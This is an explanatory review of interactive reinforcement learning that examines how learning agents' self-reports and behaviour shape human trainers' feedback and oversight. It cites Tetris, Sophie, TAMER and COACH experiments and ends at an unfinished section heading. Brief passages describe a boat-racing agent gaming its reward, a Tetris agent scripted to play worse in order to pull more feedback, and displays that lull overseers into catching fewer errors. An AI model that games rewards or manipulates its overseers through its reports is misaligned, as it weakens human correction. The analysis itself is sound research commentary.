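# How learning agents that explain themselves change the people who oversee them

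## Supervision that runs in both directions

People who train a learning machine usually send it signals, such as rewards for good moves, corrections, or approval. In two-way supervision, the machine also reports how unsure it is or what it plans to do, for example, and the person's next signal depends partly on that report. Since the machine learns from these signals, its reports affect what it learns. This arrangement appears in game-playing programs, robot arms, and AI assistants that manage a person's calendar and email.

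Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, had people train a program to play Tetris, the game in which falling pieces stack up and full rows disappear. The trainer watched each piece land and pressed one key for +1 or another for −1. In one version of the interface, a bar graph showed how unsure the program was about its moves, which the researchers calculated from how well its past training data covered them. Suppose the program fits a piece neatly into a gap and the trainer presses +1. The trainer would normally let the next, ordinary move pass, but the graph shows high uncertainty, so the trainer presses a key anyway, perhaps with less thought than before. The program then learns from a reward it would not have received without the graph.

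An *agent* here is a program or robot that chooses actions in some environment and changes its behaviour with experience. At each moment it faces a state *s* (in Tetris, the board and the falling piece) and picks an action *a*. Its *policy*, π, is the learned or fixed rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A *reward* is a number that scores what it did. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a process in which a designer writes the reward function in advance and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Writing that function is hard. In one example from the survey, an agent driving a boat in a race learned that it earned more reward by hitting special targets along the track than by heading for the finish. One way around this problem is to have a person give the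 rewards.

An *overseer* is a person who watches an agent and can correct, stop, approve or train it, and a *trainer* is an overseer whose signals the agent learns from. *Feedback* means only what passes from the person to the agent, such as rewards, corrections, labels and approvals. Li and colleagues also use the word for the bar graph, which gets confusing. A *self-report* is anything the agent uses to convey its own state to the overseer, such as its uncertainty, progress, inferred goal, plan or reasons.

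### How TAMER learns from key presses

The Tetris program in that study ran on TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2008) proposed in *TAMER* as a way for people with no technical training to teach an agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) traces a line from TAMER to a version for neural networks, and to work from 2017 in which a system learned a model of reward from people's preferences between short stretches of behaviour. That work led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly.

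TAMER treats the person's reward as something to predict. Behind the key presses it supposes a function H(s,a), the reward this trainer would give for action *a* in state *s*. The agent has no access to H, so it fits an estimate, Ĥ(s,a). The general version, which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, set out, repeats the same steps at every tick of the clock:

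1. The agent collects whatever reward *h* the trainer has given since the last tick.
2. If *h* is not zero, it compares *h* with what Ĥ predicted for the action and adjusts Ĥ to shrink the error. If *h* is zero it changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away, or may have left satisfied.
3. It computes Ĥ(s,a) for every action open to it in the new state and takes the action with the highest value.

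An ordinary reinforcement learner weighs rewards far into the future, but a TAMER agent considers only the next one, because its design assumes that the trainer has already thought about where a move leads before pressing the key. Working out which long-past action deserves credit for a late reward is one of the harder problems in reinforcement learning. An attentive trainer mostly removes it, so the agent only has to fit a function to labelled examples.

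In the 2008 program Ĥ is a weighted sum. Each action has features, numbers that describe how it changes the board, and after a reward every weight moves by a simple rule:

new weight = old weight + α × (h − prediction) × feature

Here α is a small step size. The real agent used 22 features of the board, but this example uses only the change in the number of holes (empty cells with a block above them) and the change in the height of the tallest column. Both weights start at 0, and α = 0.1. The agent drops a piece that opens two holes and raises the tallest column by one. It predicted 0 and the trainer presses −1, so the error is −1. The hole weight becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2, and the height weight becomes −0.1. The agent now predicts −0.5 for another move like that and −0.1 for a move that raises the column by one without opening a hole, so it makes the second move. The trainer presses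 +1. The error is 1 − (−0.1) = 1.1, so the height weight rises to −0.1 + 0.1 × 1.1 × 1 = 0.01, while the hole weight stays at −0.2.

After two key presses the agent avoids holes. The height weight has also risen above zero, so between two hole-free moves the agent will now pick the one that builds higher, which is a way to lose in Tetris. The trainer did not intend this and cannot see it on the board. Later presses would probably fix it, but this kind of problem motivates *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), which notes that updates from human feedback can be unreliable and sometimes counterproductive, so trainers need to be able to tell whether their feedback helped. In its experiment, people gave feedback to an agent in a simple grid world and then compared the agent's policies before and after.

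The agent behaves as the trainer wishes as long as Ĥ ranks actions in the same order as H, so that Ĥ(s,a₁) > Ĥ(s,a₂) exactly when H(s,a₁) > H(s,a₂). Ĥ does not have to match the values of H, which is part of why TAMER learns fast. With nine trainers, four of them with no background in computer science, Knox and Stone's Tetris agent cleared about 66 lines a game by its third game, while the nearest comparable program needed 120 games to clear 50. But it also stopped improving early, whereas the best self-taught Tetris programs reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could get the agent to play any better.

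### From H(s,a) to H(s,a,π,m)

Writing human feedback as H(s,a) assumes that the same action in the same state earns the same reward whenever it occurs. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) states this as a requirement that feedback be independent of the agent's current policy. Knox and Stone doubted this from the start. They suspected, but had not tested, that H was a "moving target" and that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. They therefore used a learner that updates in small steps and favours recent rewards, so that Ĥ can follow H as it drifts. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't explain why H drifts.

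In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that people tend to reward a middling step from an agent that had behaved badly and punish the same step from one that had behaved well. They therefore modelled feedback as H(s,a,π), a function of the state, the action and the agent's current policy. By 2026 this was close to a textbook point, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the idea that human feedback is not an ordinary fixed reward as the central theoretical contribution of this family of methods. The choice of function also matters in practice. Whether such algorithms settle on a good policy depends heavily on whether people give the kind of feedback the algorithm assumes, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), and the instructions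 that trainers receive can change the kind they give.

If a line of instructions can do that, a display on the screen plausibly can too, particularly because the trainer cannot observe π. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a person would have to "peer inside" the learner to give feedback that depends exactly on its policy, and in practice people estimate the policy from the actions they watch. The key press therefore depends on a guess about π, based on a handful of moves. A self-report is another source for that guess. If we write the self-report as *m*, for message, feedback becomes H(s,a,π,m).

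Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, include such a channel in their general diagram of interactive learning, where a display gives information about the agent's actions to the person rewarding it. Behaviour is informative too, so the boundary between π and *m* needs some care. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish implicit from explicit communication. When a robot arm fumbles for a chair leg, it shows its confusion implicitly, and the person uses that behaviour to estimate π. If the arm instead shows its confusion explicitly by turning a marker red on a monitor, the marker is *m*.

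An agent can influence H(s,a,π) only by behaving better or worse, but it can influence H(s,a,π,m) by changing what it reports while behaving exactly as before. A learner that fits Ĥ(s,a) does not take *m* as an input, so it attributes the display's effect on feedback to the action. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for a certain placement when the uncertainty bar is low and presses twice, for +2, when it is high, as encouragement. Ĥ for that placement will first settle near 2 and then sink towards 1 as the bar falls, although the trainer's opinion of the placement never changed.

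### What a report can change

A self-report can change how much feedback a person gives, which situations the feedback covers, its content, and whether the person steps in at all. A study that measures only one of these can easily miss changes in the others.

In an experiment with 51 people, Li and colleagues found that participants gave more feedback when shown either the agent's uncertainty or its performance. They gave the most when shown its uncertainty, but the agents played worse with that display. Feedback can also decrease. When Mathewson and Pilarski had 13 people train a simulated robot while steering it with muscle signals from an armband, the participants gave less feedback than when they only had to judge it. Nobody in that study had to read a report, but a demanding display might well compete for attention in the same way.

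The evidence on coverage is more encouraging. In an example from Habibian and colleagues, a person teaching a car to drive on a motorway might demonstrate passing, lane changes and merging more or less at random until the car indicates that it is unsure about merging. Their case study tested something similar, with twelve people teaching a robot arm to assemble a chair by guiding it by hand. When they could see only the arm's movements, they misread which chair leg it was working on 35% of the time, and so corrected it on a subtask it was not attempting. Two other set-ups showed the points the arm had learned to reach and whether it was confident about each. One used a monitor, and the other used an augmented-reality headset with a wristband that squeezed when the arm was unsure. With either set-up, the misreadings disappeared and the arm learned to place the legs more accurately. The study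 was small, and because both displays combined the arm's target with its confidence, it is unclear which information led to the improvement.

What people convey can change even when they give the same number of signals. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares demonstrations from people who received an explanation of what the robot had not yet learned with demonstrations from people who received no guidance or saw a sample of its behaviour. With the explanation, demonstrations became more varied on the missing feature. In one task, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099. But they also became more varied on several unrelated features, so they did not target the gap cleanly. The unrelated variation looks more like noise. Variation on the missing feature may be useful, since a robot can hardly learn how much a feature matters if every demonstration treats it alike,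 though the paper describes the increase as revealing a limitation of the study.

What an agent shows can also change what a person's feedback is about. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note that feedback may concern one action, a mistaken guess about the goal, a general preference, or the limits of acceptable help, and they warn against treating these as interchangeable. A bare "−1" could mean any of them, but an agent that displays its inferred goal presumably invites comments on the goal.

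An agent's reports can also affect when people step in. One of the chair-assembly participants said the monitor "helped me see exactly when to correct the robot". *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot system, BRIDGE, that asked a clarifying question after 17% of the things its users said. All the participants preferred it to a one-way version, and one said that without such questions they could not know that the robot had failed to understand them. Their preference is weak evidence that people catch more mistakes, but the remark identifies a real obstacle to catching them. However, repeated requests for approval burden users, as Mirsky and colleagues observe, and passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to judge it.

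The harm done by a missed intervention depends on how the agent responds to silence. TAMER skips its update when *h* is zero, so a trainer who stops pressing keys deprives the agent of information but doesn't otherwise harm its learning. An agent that proceeds unless someone objects treats the same silence as permission.

### Training an agent and overseeing it

A training loop uses feedback to change the agent's policy so that it behaves better later. Oversight is effective if a person detects the agent's errors in time to do something about them, whether or not the agent learns from them. A single key press can serve both purposes when it blocks a bad action, which prevents the harm and also gives the agent strong negative feedback. A −1 that arrives after a Tetris piece has landed only trains the agent, because it is too late to correct the move.

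Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" is worse than useless as an assurance of safety because it covers both control loops and information loops. In early work on remotely operated machines, the phrase described a control loop, in which a person received readings from the sensors and sent instructions back to the motors. In an information loop, somebody keeps a colleague "in the loop" by passing on news and does not normally expect the colleague to act. In their view, most deployed decision systems give the person no way to send instructions back, as a control loop would, yet the phrase reassures people by suggesting that they do. The ambiguity can also bring a legal advantage. As they read the EU's data protection rules, the right to an explanation applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so nominal human involvement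 may be enough to exempt a decision.

Wilson and colleagues accept that interactive learning of the TAMER sort is a genuine loop, but argue that nobody designed it to provide oversight. They recommend asking, whenever the phrase "human in the loop" appears, whether the person is involved in training or in the decisions of a system already trained. In the latter case, they would also ask what effect the person has and what evidence supports it. This seems right. Their claim that systems which learn from people in this way are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings is weaker, because developers routinely train language models on human ratings and then release them. But that example supports their main distinction, since rating a model's answers during training doesn't enable a person to stop a wrong answer after release.

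Training and oversight have different measures of success, so the same report from an agent can help one and harm the other. Suppose one person both trains and oversees an agent that makes 100 errors in 1,000 actions. The person catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. The agent then starts to display its progress. This keeps the person interested, so they teach it well and its errors fall to 50. But the display also reassures them, and they catch only half of those errors. Now 25 get through, five more than before, even though the agent makes half as many errors.

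Those numbers are invented, but there are reasons to take the pattern seriously. Habibian and colleagues conclude from their review that people generally come to trust robots that communicate their learning, and they count this as a benefit. Some of the work they cover infers trust from how rarely a person intervenes, so an overseer who has stopped checking would count as a success. Mirsky and colleagues aim for appropriate reliance instead of maximum acceptance, and they note that a fluent rationale can make people more willing to accept a recommendation without faithfully identifying what produced it. Experiments on over-reliance, in which people accept wrong outputs they could have caught, are directly relevant to this concern.

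A display can also harm training but help oversight, and the Tetris bar graph may be an example. It failed as a training guide because people worked on the bar at the expense of the play. An overseer who could veto moves might have found the same bar useful for deciding which ones to check. Li and colleagues did not test this. They were studying training, so they measured how well the agents played, and their trainers could not block a bad move.

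## Trainers who react to what the agent does

Even without a display, an agent's hesitations, repeated mistakes and sudden improvements can change the trainer's next reward.

### What people mean by a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie's kitchen had a shelf, a table, an oven and five objects: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Even this small kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. Sophie used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates Q(s,a), the long-run value of each action in each state. Trainers dragged the mouse up to give a reward of up to +1 or down to give a punishment of up to −1. They could also click on an object to show that the reward or punishment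 was about that object. The algorithm did not use these clicks, but the researchers recorded them to learn what people were trying to communicate.

The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Sophie had done nothing with the empty object that deserved praise, so the researchers read these rewards as guidance about what to pick up next. A Q-learner cannot use a reward this way because it credits the reward to the action it has just taken. A trainer who wants Sophie to pick up the bowl may reinforce a turn to the left instead.

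On average, 69.8% of each person's rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, so its progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been trying to encourage it, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from praise. People may also have given up on punishment because it seemed to do nothing, since a Q-learner shows no immediate reaction to a negative reward. Follow-up experiments fit both explanations. MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 paper *Teachable robots* reports that positive and negative rewards evened out when people could direct a reward at Sophie itself. When Sophie instead undid an action after a negative reward, participants felt less ignored and Sophie learned faster.

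The researchers had expected people to give less feedback as they got used to the task. Instead, rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and for many people the ratio approached or passed one. Participants described Sophie as learning in stages. Q-learning looks roughly like that from outside, with a long stretch of near-random exploration and then a visible jump after a restart. Once participants had seen that their rewards worked, they gave more of them. Unfortunately, Q-learning benefits most from rewards given early, when these trainers were still unsure whether rewards did anything. Many also tried clicking on objects, but stopped when they correctly worked out, without being told, that it made no difference to the algorithm.

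### A learner that looks before it acts

If trainers infer this much from an agent's behaviour, a designer can make that behaviour easier to interpret. Thomaz (2006) did this with gaze in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*. The new version of the game had a separate channel for guidance, in which right-clicking an object led Sophie to choose an action involving it. According to MacQuarrie, that channel alone cut the number of actions Sophie needed to learn the task by 39%.

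Before each action in the gaze version, the program listed every action whose Q-value was within a small margin of the best, and Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each. Sophie glanced at a single object when one action was clearly best, but spent four seconds looking from one object to the next when four actions involving different objects were nearly equal. The trainer could therefore see how uncertain Sophie was and what it might do next.

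More than 75 people played the game online. One group could give rewards and guidance, and another could do the same with a Sophie that used gaze. Thomaz compared when the two groups gave guidance. In the gaze group, 79% of guidance came when Sophie had three or fewer actions to choose between, compared with 85% in the other group. The share that came when it had three or more was 48% with gaze and 36% without. Both categories include choices between exactly three actions, but subtracting each figure from 100 removes the overlap. Guidance on choices between one or two actions, where it was most likely to be redundant, made up 52% of the total with gaze and 64% without. Guidance on choices between four or five made up 21% with gaze and 15% without.

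Players wasted less of their guidance when Sophie used gaze, but the evidence that gaze caused this is weaker than it first looks. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, and got p = 0.015 for the decrease and p = 0.027 for the increase. A two-tailed test would put the increase just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The Sophie with gaze also waited longer when it was more uncertain, while the version without gaze always waited for the same period, so some of the extra guidance may have come from players having longer to click. A third group, with a Sophie that stared ahead but paused for the same time as the gazing one, would have separated the two effects.

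The gaze experiment measured the timing of guidance and did not compare how quickly the two groups' agents learned. Better-timed guidance probably speeds up learning, given how much guidance helped in the earlier experiment, but that is an inference. *Sophie's Kitchen*, a short account of the project from the MIT Media Lab, claims that agents designed around people's teaching habits learned more quickly, but it doesn't separate the effect of gaze from the rest of the project.

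Another experiment in the thesis did measure how well people completed a task. Thomaz analysed sessions in which 18 people taught a robot called Leonardo the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. For nine of them, Leonardo's gaze followed their pointing and it shrugged when it failed to understand. For the other nine, it mostly looked straight ahead and revealed its state only when asked. Sessions averaged 105 seconds with the expressive version and 176 seconds with the less expressive one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). In sessions with at least two errors, the averages were 112 and 293 seconds, a significant difference (p = 0.008). In sessions with one error or none, people took slightly longer with the expressive version.

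This makes sense if the expressive behaviour mainly helped people catch mistakes. A person who pointed at the blue button and saw Leonardo still looking at the red one could fix the problem before the robot learned the wrong name. Without that cue, people often noticed the error only when the robot pressed the wrong button, and by then its cause was harder to find. The comparison relies on very few sessions, and the expressive behaviour may itself have affected which sessions had two errors. Still, it is some evidence that readable behaviour helps people oversee a robot as well as train it.

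### An agent that plays worse when feedback slows

An agent's behaviour can also pressure its trainer to give more feedback. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) tested Tetris agents that played worse when their trainers gave less feedback. The agents used TAMER, which predicts the trainer's reward for each move. The researchers reasoned that misbehaviour would attract the trainer's attention and so produce more feedback, which would help the agent learn.

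Their first experiment had varied only what people believed about their role. One group of 27 knew that they were teaching an agent, while 30 others thought they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often and produced agents of similar quality. For both measures, the data made "no difference" more than four times as probable as the alternatives the researchers considered. They then turned to what the agent did, and assigned people to three conditions:

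- With the greedy agent (19 people), every piece went where the agent predicted the highest reward.
- With the reactive agent (30 people), the quality of the moves depended on how often the trainer had recently given feedback.
- With the yoked agent (30 people), the quality of the moves followed the feedback record of a matched trainer in the reactive group, so the agent misbehaved on a similar schedule but not in response to its own trainer.

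The agent calculated feedback frequency as a divided by b, and updated both numbers after every piece:

a = 0.2 × old a + (1 if the trainer gave feedback, otherwise 0)

b = 0.2 × old b + 1

If a trainer has responded to every piece for a while, both numbers settle at 1.25 and the frequency is 1. After one missed piece, a drops to 0.25 and the frequency to 0.2. A response to the next piece raises the frequency to 0.84. The agent therefore reacted to a single lapse almost at once. It ranked the possible placements by predicted reward and chose at random among five of them: the best, the second-best, the one a quarter of the way down the ranking, the middle one and the worst. Bad placements became more likely as the frequency fell.

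To measure learning, the researchers froze a copy of each agent after every 80 moves and had it play 20 games using only its best-rated placements. The greedy group's agents learned better than the reactive group's (p = 0.015) and the yoked group's (p = 0.024), while the reactive and yoked agents did not differ significantly. Across the full sample, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they received feedback, so misbehaving didn't reliably get the reactive and yoked agents more of it.

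Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines a game, because an agent that plays badly anyway has no good behaviour to withdraw. In this smaller sample, the reactive group gave feedback more often than the greedy group, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). They nevertheless write in their introduction that tying bad moves to the trainer's feedback "increases the overall frequency" of feedback, and in their discussion they present the method as a demonstrated tool, though in one passage they limit the claim to successful trainers. The evidence is too weak to support these claims. The filter kept 16 of the 19 greedy trainers but only 10 of the 30 reactive ones, partly because it also removed anyone whose matched partner had failed. The reactive trainers who remained may have been unusually attentive to begin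 with.

The firmer result is that the agent learned worse, but the cause is unclear. Feedback on bad moves may have helped the agent tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, which is little use when it has to choose the best one. Frustrated trainers may also have given worse feedback. Knox and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by keeping the same moves, replacing the human rewards with those of a fixed scoring rule, and checking whether the gap remains.

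The researchers also point out that the reactive agent's bad moves, which were meant to change the trainer's behaviour, don't fit the usual division of actions into exploitation (doing what currently looks best) and exploration (trying something else to see whether it is better). In this case the researchers had written the rule for these moves themselves, so the agent had not learned to make them.

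### Rating the same step differently

The evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy comes from an experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid by the fastest route that avoided green squares. The researchers told participants that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them an example of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a long detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise).

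The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, so people's feedback had no effect on it. In the first two walks, the dog behaved badly for one group, alright for another and well for the third. In the third and last walk, it behaved alright for everyone, so one group saw it improve, one saw no change and one saw it get worse. The first step of that walk was identical for all three groups, but its average rating was +9.8 from people whose dog had improved, −18.3 from those whose dog had stayed the same and −10.8 from those whose dog had got worse.

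The improving dog's ratings differed significantly from those of the steady and worsening dogs (p < 0.01), which is hard to explain if feedback depends only on the state and the action. But the steady and worsening dogs' ratings did not differ significantly from each other, and the steady dog had the lower average. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people praise improvement than that they punish decline.

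MacGlashan and colleagues propose that the *advantage function* describes this kind of feedback:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here Q(s,a) is the total reward expected if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy, with later rewards counting for less. V(s) is the total expected if the agent instead follows its policy from *s* onward, so it is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the agent picks each action. A positive advantage means the action is better than the agent's average choice in that state.

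MacGlashan and colleagues use a choice between three actions to show how the same action can earn praise and later punishment. Suppose the dog's first step commits it to a route, with invented values of 0 for walking through the green squares, 5 for the detour and 10 for the shortest path. Suppose also that the dog behaves perfectly everywhere else, so these values stay fixed while its choice of route changes.

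| Stage of training | Chance of green squares / detour / shortest path | V(s) | A(s, detour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% / 5% / 5% | 0.75 | +4.25 |
| Middle | 5% / 90% / 5% | 5 | 0 |
| Late | 5% / 5% / 90% | 9.25 | −4.25 |

Early on, the detour is much better than the dog's usual behaviour, so the trainer praises it. Once the detour is the usual behaviour, the trainer gives no feedback, and after the dog has learned the shortest path, the detour is a mistake. Professional animal trainers learn to work this way. They reward a rough version of a behaviour, reduce the reward as it becomes a habit, and then reward only something better.

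The experiment only partly matches the table. The steady dog always took the detour, so the detour's advantage would be 0, yet participants gave the dog clearly negative ratings. They had all seen the good dog's route, so perhaps they also compared the detour with the best available path. If so, their feedback depended on both the dog's current policy and an ideal one.

### COACH

A learning algorithm can make use of this kind of feedback if it treats each signal as a comment on its current policy. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues designed for this purpose, changes the policy directly:

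Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

The numbers θ determine the policy, α is a small step size, *f* is the trainer's feedback and π(s,a) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s,a) makes that action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for common actions getting feedback more often than rare ones.

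In the early row of the table, the dog takes the detour 5% of the time. With the policy formula and step size from the researchers' simulations, a single feedback of +4.25 raises that to about 7%. In the middle row, feedback of 0 changes nothing, and in the late row, feedback of −4.25 makes the detour less likely. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage, the updates on average change the policy in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. With suitable step sizes, the policy then settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

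TAMER and COACH respond differently when praise fades. In TAMER, a smaller reward than usual lowers the estimate for that action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They trained it with many quick rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it started moving forward. The reward was positive but smaller than the earlier bursts, so the estimate for staying still fell below the estimate for moving. With COACH, any positive reward makes the rewarded action more likely.

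The researchers also compared the algorithms in a simulated grid world, using three kinds of computer-generated feedback. When the feedback equalled the advantage, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs failed to reach the goal within the time limit in any of 100 attempts. When the feedback depended only on the state and the action, both did well and TAMER was slightly better. When the only signals were a reward at the goal and penalties for forbidden squares, COACH did poorly until the researchers added a memory that also applied feedback to earlier steps.

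These tests don't show that ordinary people give the kind of feedback that suits COACH. The simulated trainer computed the advantage from the agent's exact policy, which no human trainer can see. On the real TurtleBot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including two that TAMER failed to learn, but the trainer was one of the researchers and used the strategies that COACH supports.

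### Beliefs about what the agent can do

MacGlashan and colleagues suggested future research on how people's picture of an agent's policy differs from the real one. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related question for people who compare two stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer. An earlier model of such preferences assumes that people judge each action as if the agent will behave optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal policy with π_belief, the policy that the person imagines the agent will follow. In their study with human participants, simple interventions could change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities, which significantly changed their preferences.

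This supports the broader claim that feedback depends on how the person pictures the agent, but it doesn't establish what they picture. Dandekar and colleagues note that people may imagine the agent's current policy, similar agents they have met, or the best such an agent could do. MacGlashan and colleagues' model uses only the current policy.

The best belief about the agent for training may be different again. In one of Dandekar and colleagues' examples, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky action that leads to a second choice, where the right move earns +10 and the wrong one −10. Suppose a person believes the agent will choose correctly 90% of the time. The risky action then looks worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the person prefers it. If the trained agent chooses correctly only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −2, and the person has taught the agent to take the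 worse option. An overly pessimistic person makes the opposite mistake and teaches a capable agent to take the safe action.

Dandekar and colleagues therefore argue that people should judge actions by assuming that the agent will follow the best policy that training on their answers could produce. They also prove a limit on the harm from a wrong belief. If the person's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal estimate by δ, the trained policy's expected reward is at most δ/(1 − γ) below the best achievable, where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can lower expected reward by up to 10. The proof assumes that the person's answers contain no random error and that the trained policy matches all of them, which real training rarely achieves. In their simulations, assuming that the agent would behave optimally was often not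 the best belief. A person who watches only the agent's current behaviour has to guess at its later abilities, so a description of those abilities, accurate or not, could change the preferences from which the agent learns.

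## A Tetris agent that displays its uncertainty or its score

Li, Hung and colleagues first reported the Tetris experiment in 2013, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, and their later journal article added a simulation of the trainers. One group of trainers saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty, another saw a graph of its score, measured in lines cleared, and a control group saw only the game. All three groups trained the same TAMER agent, which learns to predict its trainer's key presses. The learning algorithm had no access to the numbers on either graph, so a graph could affect what the agent learned only by changing what the trainer did.

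### What the graphs showed

The researchers recruited 70 people aged 19 to 63 from more than ten countries and randomly assigned them to the groups. They later removed 19 people who either never started or trained more than one agent because they used the wrong ID when they came back. That left 16 people in the control group, 19 with the uncertainty graph and 16 with the score graph. Participants could train their agent as often as they liked over seven days.

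The score graph had one bar per game, and its height was the number of lines cleared. The uncertainty graph had one bar per piece. A pink bar appeared before the piece landed, and if the trainer pressed a key, the graph redrew the bar at its new height. The vertical axis said only "high" and "low". The height came from this formula:

U(s) = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

The program described each state *s* of the board with 46 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. It then found the three most similar states in which the trainer had already given feedback, measuring similarity by straight-line distance in 46 dimensions. Their distances from the current state, from nearest to farthest, are d₁, d₂ and d₃.

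Suppose the three distances are 2, 4 and 6. The uncertainty is 0.55 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 6 = 3.2. When the trainer presses a key, the current state joins the list of states with feedback. Its distance from itself is 0, so the three nearest distances are now 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty drops to 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.2.

The bar falls by the same amount whether the trainer pressed +1 or −1, and whether or not the judgement was right. If a trainer praised a move and then punished the same move on an almost identical board, the bar would be very low, even though the conflicting feedback should make the agent uncertain. The formula also leaves out the action, so it can't show when the agent is unsure which of two placements to choose. It doesn't put the 46 numbers on a common scale either, and half of them are squares of the other half. When the tallest column grows from 14 rows to 15,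 its height rises by 1 but the square rises by 29, so tall stacks can look very unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues wanted to see how trainers would react to a display of uncertainty. They chose a simple measure, which they knew was crude, because they expected it to draw as much feedback as possible.

### How the trainers reacted

Both graphs kept people training for longer. The table gives the 2013 paper's reported increases over the control group, along with how well the agents played in the end.

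| Group | Time spent training | Pieces placed | Key presses | Final lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | – | – | 926.5 |
| Uncertainty graph | +128% | +274% | +390% | 645.1 |
| Score graph | +220% | +565% | +165% | 1,241.8 |

The journal article reports 3.9 times more key presses with the uncertainty graph and 1.7 times more with the score graph. The first figure could mean 3.9 times the control group's total, or 390% more, which would be 4.9 times the total. Both increases were large on either reading, and both were statistically significant. The only increase in the table that was not significant at the usual threshold was in the number of pieces placed with the uncertainty graph (p = 0.076).

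The two groups also trained differently. On either reading of the percentages, the score group pressed a key only about 30 to 40% as often per piece as the control group, while the uncertainty group pressed about 30 to 40% more often than the control group. The score group also got through its pieces at least twice as fast, which was possible because trainers could adjust the falling speed. Apparently many people with the score graph sped up the game and watched, while people with the uncertainty graph kept pressing keys. These are ratios of group averages, so a few people who trained for a very long time could strongly affect them. But the uncertainty group was still giving more feedback than the others after 6,000 pieces.

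### Did the agents play any differently?

To measure learning, the researchers saved a copy of each agent after every 200 pieces and had it play 20 games without its trainer. By the end of training, the score group's agents cleared about a third more lines than the control group's, and the uncertainty group's agents cleared about a third fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.27 for the score group and p = 0.24 for the uncertainty group).

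Even these p-values overstate the evidence. The researchers used one-tailed tests because they had predicted that both graphs would improve play. Play got worse with the uncertainty graph, so a test in the predicted direction would have given p = 0.76, and the reported 0.24 must be for the opposite direction. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.54 for the score graph and 0.48 for the uncertainty graph.

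The uncertainty group's result was 281 lines below the control group's, and the p-values imply a standard error of roughly 400 lines for that difference. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 1,100 fewer lines than the control group to about 500 more. We can't tell from this experiment whether the uncertainty graph did serious harm, did nothing or helped.

Li and colleagues note that the uncertainty group was the worst of the three throughout training and the score group the best. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same agents appear at every point on the curve. When someone stopped training, the researchers also carried that agent's final result forward to all later points, so a few very good or very bad agents could keep the groups in the same order throughout.

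The abstract and conclusion of the journal article report that performance increased only with the score graph, but the results section reports that the differences were not significant. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the graphs changed how people trained.

### Where the trainers gave feedback

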